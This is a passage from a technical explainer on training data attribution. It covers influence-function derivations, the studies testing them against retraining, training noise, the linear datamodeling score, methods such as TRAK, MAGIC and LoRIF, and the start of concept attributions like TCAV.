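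3. The new weights $\hat\theta + \Delta$ are also at a minimum, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$.
4. If $\Delta$ is small, $\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta)$ is roughly $H\Delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $R$. Ignoring terms that multiply $\varepsilon$ by $\Delta$, which are smaller still, leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0$.
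5. Solving for $\Delta$ and setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ gives $\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$.
6. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example converts the change in the weights into a change in that loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

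Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ denotes the weights after training without $z$. A positive result means removing $z$ makes the test prediction worse.

The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ gives the direction in which the weights would move if $z$ were removed from the training set, and the inverse Hessian determines how far. The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$, and so how strongly the other training examples limit the movement. With a single weight, the gradient is divided by the curvature, so doubling the curvature halves the movement. With many weights, the curvature can be high in some directions and low in others, so an example with a small gradient can still have a large influence if that gradient lies in a direction of low curvature.

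A training example's influence on a prediction can differ a lot from its similarity to the test example. When Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the training images that hurt its prediction for a particular 7 were themselves 7s.

### The mean of three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number $\theta$. If the loss is $\tfrac12 (x - \theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 3. The second derivative of the loss is 1, so $H = 1$, and the gradient for a number $x$ is $3 - x$. The formula therefore estimates that leaving out $x$ changes the mean by $(3 - x)/3$.

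| Number left out | New mean | Actual change | Estimated change | Estimated new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1 | +0.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.33 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 2 |

Every estimate is two-thirds of the true change, but the order is right, with leaving out 6 mattering most, then 1, then 2. These estimates would score perfectly on a rank-correlation test but fail a strict version of Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition.

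The error comes from the terms ignored in step 4. $H$ includes the curvature from all three numbers, but only two remain after a removal, so the mean moves further than the formula predicts. With 1,000 numbers, the estimate would be 99.9 per cent of the true change. The formula still ranks the numbers correctly because the curvature is the same everywhere in this example. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights change, so the formula can also get the order wrong.

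Koh and Liang compared their estimates with retraining on handwritten digits. They first used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has only one minimum. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. They then tried an image network that had not fully converged. It had only 2,616 weights, and a ResNet-50 has almost 10,000 times as many. The small network's loss didn't curve upwards in every direction, so they added a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a fix called damping. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

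### Larger networks

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) investigated whether this success extends to larger networks. They began with small networks trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers described by four measurements, because they could calculate the exact Hessian for networks of that size. They picked the test flower with the highest loss, left out the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time, and continued training from the existing weights each time.

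For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. The Hessian was exact, so approximating it can't explain the low correlations.

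They repeated the test with larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They then removed the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on each test image, again one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations, with the networks ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
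|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The estimates are good for the smallest network and poor for the ResNet-50, with a less consistent pattern for the networks in between. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Correlations also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 even for the smallest network.

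Each figure comes from only 40 retrainings, and two unrelated rankings of 40 items have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty. The MNIST results for the ResNet-50 are therefore indistinguishable from chance, and many of the smaller differences in the table could be noise. The test also lacks a control ranking. It shows how well the formula orders the top 40 images among themselves, but not whether removing them has a larger effect than removing 40 random images, which is probably what someone debugging a model most wants to know.

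### One photograph in 1.2 million

Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and picked two test photographs at random, a kit fox and a Gila monster. For each, they estimated the influence of all 1.2 million training images and selected the top 50. They then removed these images one at a time, each time training the network for two more passes through the data, about 5 per cent of the original training, rather than retraining it from scratch. For both photographs, the ordinary and rank correlations between estimated and measured influence were below 0.15.

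The ImageNet result is inconclusive evidence of failure on a large network with standard training, because the retraining results were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes without removing any image, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Changes of this size could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million. Even a perfect estimate would correlate poorly with such noisy measurements.

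Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images to get a clearer signal, which is also how the linear datamodeling score reduces training noise. But in their own preliminary attempt with groups, the correlations for a ResNet-18 were still low, ranging from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

### Running the fragility tests again

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of depth or width. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, they computed influence for, and retrained, only the final layer. Training a final layer on fixed features amounts to logistic regression, for which the formula ought to work, and this may explain why depth made so little difference.

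They reproduced the decline on larger networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, only a small fully connected network had a significant correlation. But they blame the validation procedure and conclude there is no evidence that influence functions are unfaithful.

One of their objections is that rank correlation can mislead. They show two sets of estimates that both have a correlation of about 0.85 with retraining, although one matches the true changes except for scale and the other deviates considerably. The example is a good reason to distrust a high rank correlation, but it doesn't explain a low one.

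Their objection to continuing from the trained weights is more serious. When they did this, the loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped around on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had compared this shortcut with retraining from scratch and got similar correlations from both. This supports the shortcut for the networks they checked, but they didn't run the comparison on ImageNet. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also found that estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression and poorly for multilayer networks, and examined what the formula estimates instead.

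### Five assumptions, four of them repairable

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) looked for a mathematical cause of the mismatch and identified five assumptions that are doubtful for modern networks.

| Assumption | Problem in neural networks | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| There is one best set of weights for each weighting of the training data | The loss is not convex, and training often ends at a saddle point | If the Hessian is invertible, a matching point exists near the trained weights, and the same formula finds it |
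| Inverting the Hessian is numerically stable | Most curvatures are near zero, and some are negative | Use only the directions with the largest curvature |
| The path of training doesn't matter | Retraining may not end at the matching point | Follow the weights through every step |
| The effects of separate training steps simply add up | A change at one step alters all the later ones | Add a term for the effect of earlier steps |
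| The change in the weights stays proportional to the change in the data | Small differences between two training runs grow | None for long training |

TracIn, an alternative to the Hessian formula, relies on the assumption that the effects of training steps can be added up. It sums products of gradients over the course of training. The result doesn't depend on the order of the steps, which can't be right if each step starts where the last one ended.

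The last assumption is the one that Schioppa and colleagues could not repair. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates, or step sizes, up to step $T$. They proved that when training gives some examples an extra weight of $\varepsilon$, the distance between the new weights and the original ones is at most

$$\|\theta_{\varepsilon,T} - \theta_{0,T}\| \le C\,\varepsilon\, S\,\big(1 + e^{2AS}\big)$$

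where $C$ limits how much the extra weight can change the gradient and $A$ limits how quickly the loss and its gradient can vary. To see what exponential growth would mean, suppose each training step widens the gap by 1 per cent. The gap would be 2.7 times as wide after 100 steps and about 21,000 times as wide after 1,000. By then the two networks would be in different parts of the loss surface, and the gradients measured at the start would say little about either.

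An upper bound only shows that exponential growth is possible. To test whether it happens, Schioppa and colleagues increased the weight of 16 training examples and continued training a BERT model on film reviews and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The gap grew exponentially in both models, quickly at first and then more slowly.

They then tested whether influence scores lose accuracy as a result. Using 32 training examples and 16 test examples, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time and recorded the losses on the test examples after every step. All runs used the same data order and other random choices. For BERT, the influence scores correlated well with the changes in loss for the first few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily. Since the runs shared the same random choices, ordinary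 training noise can't fully explain the poor match with retraining.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of a short period of further training, but not of retraining. They consider it a mistake to test the scores against leave-one-out retraining. But people usually consult a training-point ranking to find out where a prediction came from, and they can't learn that from a forecast of the next few training steps. If we define influence by leaving an example out, as Koh and Liang did, the decline in predictive power as training continues is evidence that the estimates are unfaithful.

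### Correcting errors in 50 steps

A short-term forecast can still be useful. For each wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and trained the model for up to 50 more steps with extra weight on these examples. In another version, they used the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction and kept their original labels. As a control, they relabelled random examples that shared the wrongly predicted label.

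Both versions corrected far more of BERT's errors than the control did. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by an average of only 2 per cent over the control, and using the opposing examples didn't help. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an example that opposes the wrong answer doesn't necessarily support the right one. Only 54 per cent of the opposing examples had the desired label.

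The BERT result shows that the scores contain information about the model. It doesn't show that the selected examples caused the original error, since training on relabelled examples could correct an error that those examples didn't cause.

### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights by training only a small set of added weights. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful examples with various numbers of harmless ones. When a fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was harmful.

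When half the training examples were harmful, three influence methods found a harmful one at least 92 per cent of the time on Llama 2. When only 8 per cent were harmful, the rate fell to between 0.1 and 7.3 per cent, which is worse than picking at random. On Mistral the rate was 10 to 21 per cent. Choosing the training example whose internal representation in the model was most similar to the answer's found a harmful one at least 96 per cent of the time on both models.

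This comparison favours similarity-based methods, because harmful examples tend to resemble other harmful examples. It also doesn't measure influence as defined by leaving one example out of training. If the model can learn the same thing from any of 20 harmful examples, removing one of them may change nothing. Li and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method selected. For recognising emotions and transforming sentences, the examples selected by similarity produced better models than those selected by influence. For arithmetic problems, the methods did about equally well.

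They suggest three reasons for the failures. The most convincing is that damping overwhelms the rest of the Hessian in very large models, so the formula reduces to comparing gradients. This fits their finding that methods with and without the Hessian gave similar results. Another is uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. The third is that changes in a model's weights don't reliably reflect changes in its behaviour. Fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance whether the examples were harmful or harmless, but only the harmful ones made it comply with most harmful requests. But that comparison ignores the direction the weights moved, which the influence formula accounts for by multiplying by the gradient of the test loss.

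Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used retraining to find out which training data mattered. They trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported particular facts. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because there the removed sentences as a group had evidently made a difference. They then counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence came from that group.

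With the best of three influence methods, the share was 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars" and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". For facts it was at most 35 per cent. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 100 per cent for reflexives. It did about as well as the best influence method on one other construction and worse on the rest.

The influence scores could still be right even if the share is low. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself". Most of the highly ranked sentences outside the removed group had some grammatical connection of this kind. For facts, about two-thirds of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France. Such sentences may have some real effect, but Sindlinger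 and colleagues did not test this by removing them one by one.

Some researchers no longer present the scores as predictions of leave-one-out retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which also applies influence functions to grammar, interprets a score as how much the trained model's preferences change when a training sentence is given more weight. That interpretation is easier to defend, but it doesn't show what the model would have learned without the sentence.

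## When retraining gives no single answer

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Someone who retrains a network without one photograph therefore sees the effect of the photograph mixed with the effect of chance.

Suppose leaving a photograph out of the training set raises the loss on a test image by 0.001 on average, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between one run with the photograph and one without it has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.05, or about 0.07, which is seventy times the effect. Averaging over $R$ pairs of runs divides this standard deviation by $\sqrt{R}$, so it takes 20,000 pairs to reduce it to 0.0005, half the effect.

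### What influence functions do predict

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues split the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. The first arises because influence functions describe a small move away from the trained weights, while retraining from scratch starts elsewhere and may end at very different weights. The second comes from damping, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. The third arises because many networks are still changing when training stops, so if training continues without one example, much of the change may come from the extra training. The last two are approximation errors, from treating the change as proportional to the example's weight in the training loss and from inverting the Hessian only approximately.

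The study deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer. In the neural networks, the starting point, damping and early stopping caused most of the mismatch. The approximation errors were usually at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question. Their name for the right answer to it is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that result from making the trained network worse at one example $(x, t)$ while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly the same:

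$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L\big(f(\theta, x), t\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

$\theta^s$ are the trained weights, whether or not training had converged, and $f$ is the network's output. The first term penalises changes to the predictions on the $N$ training examples. $D$ is the Bregman divergence, which for the loss $\tfrac12(y - t)^2$ is half the squared difference between the new and old predictions. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third penalises moving the weights away from $\theta^s$.

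As an example of stopping early, suppose we fit a single number $\theta$ to the values 1, 2 and 6. The best fit is their mean, 3, but training stops at 2.5. Without damping, the changes from 2.5 are as follows.

| Number left out | Training continued without it | PBRF | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.5 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.75 | −1.17 |

Continuing to train on all three numbers would have raised $\theta$ by 0.5, and every figure for continued training includes that increase. This makes leaving out 2 seem to matter as much as leaving out 6. The influence estimates don't include the increase and are exactly two-thirds of the PBRF values.

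Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss from each procedure, using image networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
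| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates match the PBRF well but hardly match retraining at all. The poor match with retraining is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation comes from 20 randomly chosen examples. Most of them probably had effects so small that the randomness in a single retraining could easily hide them.

Influence functions closely match the PBRF, but this may not make them faithful, because the PBRF measures something different from retraining. Bae and colleagues point out that people looking for mislabelled or influential examples don't need the exact result of leave-one-out retraining, and that the effect of extra training is only a nuisance to them. This is a good reason to use the scores for that purpose. But the close match was to be expected, because the PBRF builds in the same starting point, damping and early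 stopping that separate influence functions from retraining. The analyst also chooses the damping constant $\lambda$, and changing it changes the quantity the scores estimate.

Whether the network would still have answered "wolf" without a certain training photograph is a question about a network that never saw it. The PBRF instead describes a network that learned from the photograph and then became slightly worse at classifying it. A good match with the PBRF therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, if faithfulness means agreeing with what happens when the photograph is removed from the training data.

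### Predicting a distribution

Another response to training noise is to change what a ranking should predict. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data.

A training example can affect a network's predictions without changing their average. Suppose networks trained with a certain photograph give a test image a "wolf" probability of 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half, while networks trained without it always give 0.5. The photograph's average effect is zero, but including it makes the prediction vary from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report finding training examples that drastically change the distribution of predictions without necessarily changing the mean.

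They also derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training process, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. This weakens the objection that the formula makes no sense for neural networks, but the formula may still be inaccurate for a particular network, since a prediction can be right about the distribution and wrong about most individual runs.

### The linear datamodeling score

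The linear datamodeling score (LDS) reduces the noise problem by removing many examples at once. The experimenter draws random subsets, each usually half the size of the training data, and trains several networks on every subset. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over many test examples.

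Suppose four training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 5, 3, 2 and −1 for one test image, and the experimenter trains networks on four of the possible pairs.

| Training subset | Predicted output | Average actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 2.1 |
| B, C | 5 | 1.2 |
| A, D | 4 | 1.6 |
| C, D | 1 | 0.4 |

The prediction puts the second and third subsets in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.8. The scale of the scores doesn't affect the LDS, and unrelated scores have an expected LDS of zero.

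A ranking can do well on this test and badly on leave-one-out retraining. If training examples A and B are duplicates, leaving out either one may change nothing, while leaving out both changes the output a lot. Giving each half the credit then predicts the effect of retraining on random halves of the data reasonably well, but wrongly predicts the effect of removing only one of them. The same problem arose for integrated gradients with two interchangeable inputs.

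### How much noise remains

Even LDS results contain some training noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured it by training 20 or 40 models on each of several hundred random halves. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance between the subsets' average outputs. If the experimenter averages $R$ runs per subset, a method whose true correlation is $\rho$ will appear to have a correlation of

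$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the highest result that a perfect method could expect.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Best possible, 1 run per subset | Best possible, 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, QNLI (matching questions with sentences) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

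The formula is for ordinary correlation, but Vary and colleagues found that rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02.

The CIFAR-10 figure also gives a rough estimate of the noise in removing single images. If the effects of the 50,000 training images add up, the output's variance is 12,500 times as large across random halves of them as across training sets that each lack a different image, so $\lambda$ for single images would be about 43,000. With one retraining per image, even a perfect ranking would have a correlation of only 0.005 with the results, and raising this to 0.9 would take about 180,000 retrainings per image. Using the same random choices in every run could reduce the noise, but low correlations from a few leave-one-out runs are very weak evidence about a method's faithfulness on a dataset of this size.

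Vary and colleagues correct the LDS by estimating the noise from at least two runs per subset and subtracting its contribution. This reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a bias that comes from using only $M$ subsets. If $\hat\rho$ is the measured rank correlation and $\hat\tau$ is Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order), the corrected value is

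$$\frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M - 2}$$

In the example with four subsets, $\hat\rho$ is 0.8 and $\hat\tau$ is 4/6, so the corrected value is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, even though the prediction put two subsets in the wrong order. The correction is right only on average, so it is useful when the score covers many test examples. With 2,000 test images from CIFAR-10, the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96.

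### TRAK, unrolling and MAGIC

*TRAK* (2023) introduced the LDS together with a method designed to do well on it. The method treats the network as linear in its weights, compresses each example's gradient with a random projection, and uses a formula to approximate the effect of leaving one example out of the resulting simple model. It then averages the results over multiple trained networks (20 or 100 in the main versions). The paper also reports versions that need less compute because they use partly trained networks or several checkpoints from one run.

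*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses these steps mathematically. The leave-one-out formula adds negligible error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot of error, but TRAK can still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. It may lose this ability if it uses too few projections. The proofs only cover models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most large networks.

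Averaging over many networks also makes the ranking describe how the data tend to affect predictions under a training procedure. This raises the ranking's LDS, because the LDS also averages over runs. A user who wants to know why one network predicted "wolf" may need a different ranking.

Unrolling follows a single run instead. It differentiates the final weights with respect to the weight given to an example, going through every training step, so it takes account of the learning rate and of when the example appeared. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) shows that this matters most in directions where the loss has little curvature. The influence function divides a gradient $g$ by the curvature $h$, whereas $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ move a weight by only

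$$\frac{g}{h}\big(1 - (1 - \eta h)^T\big)$$

With $h = 0.001$, $\eta = 0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the influence function predicts a movement of $1{,}000g$, but training moves the weight by only about $95g$. When $h = 1$, the predicted and actual movements are both $g$.

Full unrolling takes a lot of computation. The 2024 paper's method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments. It treats the gradients and curvature as stationary within each segment (*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, 2025). On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues ran SOURCE with six checkpoints from each training run and averaged up to 30 runs. Because SOURCE needs these checkpoints, anyone who has only the finished model can't use it.

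*MAGIC* (2025) reports predictions of how outputs change with the training data that are near-exact by standard metrics. It computes the exact derivative of one output with respect to the weight of every training example by differentiating through the whole training process. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one such derivative gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data. Each output needs its own derivative, which takes about as much computation as training the model, so explaining 1,000 answers would take roughly as much as training the model 1,000 times.

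If independent tests confirm this result, it will be a strong counterexample to the claim that training-point rankings must be unfaithful. Schioppa and colleagues' bound allowed small differences between training runs to grow exponentially, but the derivative can apparently still be a good guide in practice. The derivative describes one run with its particular starting weights and data order, so it estimates what would happen if that run were repeated with different data.

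### What cheaper rankings achieve on GPT-2

Most users will need a method that takes less compute. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared several in *LoRIF*, using GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on about 233,000 passages from Wikipedia (the WikiText-103 dataset) and calculated the LDS from 100 random halves of the data, training five models on each half. Their own method, LoRIF, stores compressed versions of the training gradients, which lets it use larger projections. The times are for scoring 487 test passages and don't include preparation.

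| Method | LDS | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
| Gradient similarity, no Hessian | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

LoGRA and TrackStar use projected gradients, like TRAK. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer and recalculates the training gradients for each batch of test passages, which is why it takes so long.

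All the methods that use a Hessian clearly beat chance, and they do far worse without it. Representation similarity is almost useless here, although it was by far the best way to find harmful fine-tuning examples in the experiments on Llama 2 and Mistral. Finding examples that resemble the answer is evidently a different task from predicting the effects of removing data.

Training noise can't explain why the scores are so far below 1. On the smaller WikiText-2 dataset, Vary and colleagues got an LDS of 0.464 by averaging EK-FAC scores over ten GPT-2 models. Correcting for training noise using their formula, with $\lambda = 0.39$ and five runs per subset, raises this only to about 0.48.

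Part of the remaining error comes from approximating the Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared increasingly rough approximations on small networks that classified 8 by 8 pixel images of digits, using about 5,000 retrainings for each setting. The exact Hessian generally gave the highest LDS. Scores fell when the approximation left out the network's curvature, then fell further when it also left out the interactions between layers, and again when it left out finer structure within each layer. The LDS also fell as networks became deeper, whichever approximation was used.

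The size of an approximation error was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the LDS. After ten passes through the data, ignoring the network's own curvature accounted for 3.5 per cent of the total approximation error but about 72 per cent of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the drop. These problems could be worse for large models, because their exact Hessian is impractical to compute and they are rarely trained for 1,000 passes, but the digit networks are too small for estimating how much worse.

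### Removing one passage from a small dataset

Li, Le and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test that accounts for training noise. They used only 1,024 training passages, so that each could have a noticeable effect, and picked 50 of them at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 small once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and data order, which should cancel much of the noise.

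The average rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.4 means the ranking puts about 64 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The narrow confidence intervals, about ±0.012, reflect only the choice of test passages. A different set of 50 removals could have given a noticeably different result.

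This is much better evidence than earlier tests with one run per example, and it shows that the scores contain information about the effect of removing a single passage. However, the conditions were favorable to the scores, because the experimenters averaged them over 50 trained models and used a training set of only 1,024 passages, where each passage has far more influence than it would in a normal training set.

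On the full dataset, the researchers removed groups of passages chosen separately for each of ten test passages. Removing the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked highest, about 0.05 per cent of the data, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a text) on the test passage by 0.87. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked passages reduced it by 0.07. When they removed 10 per cent of the data, perplexity rose by 7.87 for the highest-ranked passages and fell by 2.65 for the lowest-ranked. The groups in each comparison were the same size, so the difference must come from which passages were removed. A simple text search might also have found passages whose removal raises perplexity, and comparing LoRIF with such a search would show how much the gradients added.

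### Larger models and repeated facts

Li, Le and colleagues consider it infeasible to calculate the LDS for their larger models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion weights, so they trained each model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the answer became. The best LoRIF settings gave increases of 0.99 per cent for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.39 per cent for the 70-billion-weight model. On GPT-2 small, this measure agreed well with the LDS for gradient-based methods, but the agreement with retraining might not extend to models hundreds of times larger. The measure also tests only one step of further training, a short-term effect of the kind that influence functions already predict well.

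Larger training sets also tend to repeat the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. They checked how many of the documents stating a fact each method ranked at the top for a question about it. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's success rate fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 and EK-FAC's fell from 70 to 45, while keyword search did well throughout.

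They trace part of the problem to the loss used for the gradients. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is $(1 - p)$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This factor is only 0.01 for a token that the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence, even if that token states the fact. On one dataset with 50 documents per fact, plain gradient similarity had a success rate of 1 per cent. The rate rose to 100 per cent when they used the log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

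These success rates don't measure the effect of removing a document, which may be negligible when 49 others teach the same fact. But Yu and colleagues also found that using the log-odds improved the results of retraining tests on another dataset by a factor of up to 4.9. Some of the unfaithfulness therefore comes from how people calculate the scores, and fixing that part doesn't require training the model differently.

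Training-point rankings can partly predict the effect of removing groups of examples. When half of a 124-million-weight language model's training data is removed, several practical methods predict the effects better than chance, though not accurately, and MAGIC may predict them almost exactly with much more computation. For single examples, the evidence of modest success comes from a very small training set, and the failures reported on larger datasets are hard to separate from training noise. At 7 billion weights and above, there is too little evidence from retraining to say whether the rankings are faithful, even for groups.

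## Concept attributions and the removal of concepts

An experimenter can measure the effect of a training photograph by leaving it out and retraining the network. A concept such as "snow" is harder to remove, because it may fill one photograph and cover only a corner of another, and no labelled part of the network represents it. The analyst has to locate the concept before scoring it, so a concept attribution can fail either because the score is wrong or because the analyst has scored something other than snow.

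### Turning a concept into a direction

TCAV, introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), represents a concept, such as snow, as a direction in a network's activations. The analyst runs photographs with and without snow through the network up to a chosen layer, records that layer's activations as a list of numbers $h$ for each photograph, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept's direction, $v_C$, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the snow photographs.

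Let $f_k(h)$ be the score that the rest of the network gives to class $k$. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla f_k(h) \cdot v_C$$

which measures how fast the "wolf" score rises as the activity moves a tiny step towards snow. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_k$, for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

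If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 wolf photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A concept that raises the model's "wolf" output by a negligible amount in every photograph would have a TCAV score of 1, so a high score doesn't imply that removing the concept would have a large effect. Because the sensitivity is a gradient, it also has the same saturation problem as pixel gradients.

### Finding concepts without labels

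TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thought of. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) reviews methods that search for concepts automatically. One such method, ACE, cuts photographs into segments of different sizes, records the network's activity on each segment and clusters the segments that produce similar activity. A person looking through a cluster may notice that all its segments show snow.

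CRAFT instead factorises the activity. If each row of $H$ is the activity for one patch of an image, CRAFT looks for two tables without negative numbers such that

$$H \approx U V$$

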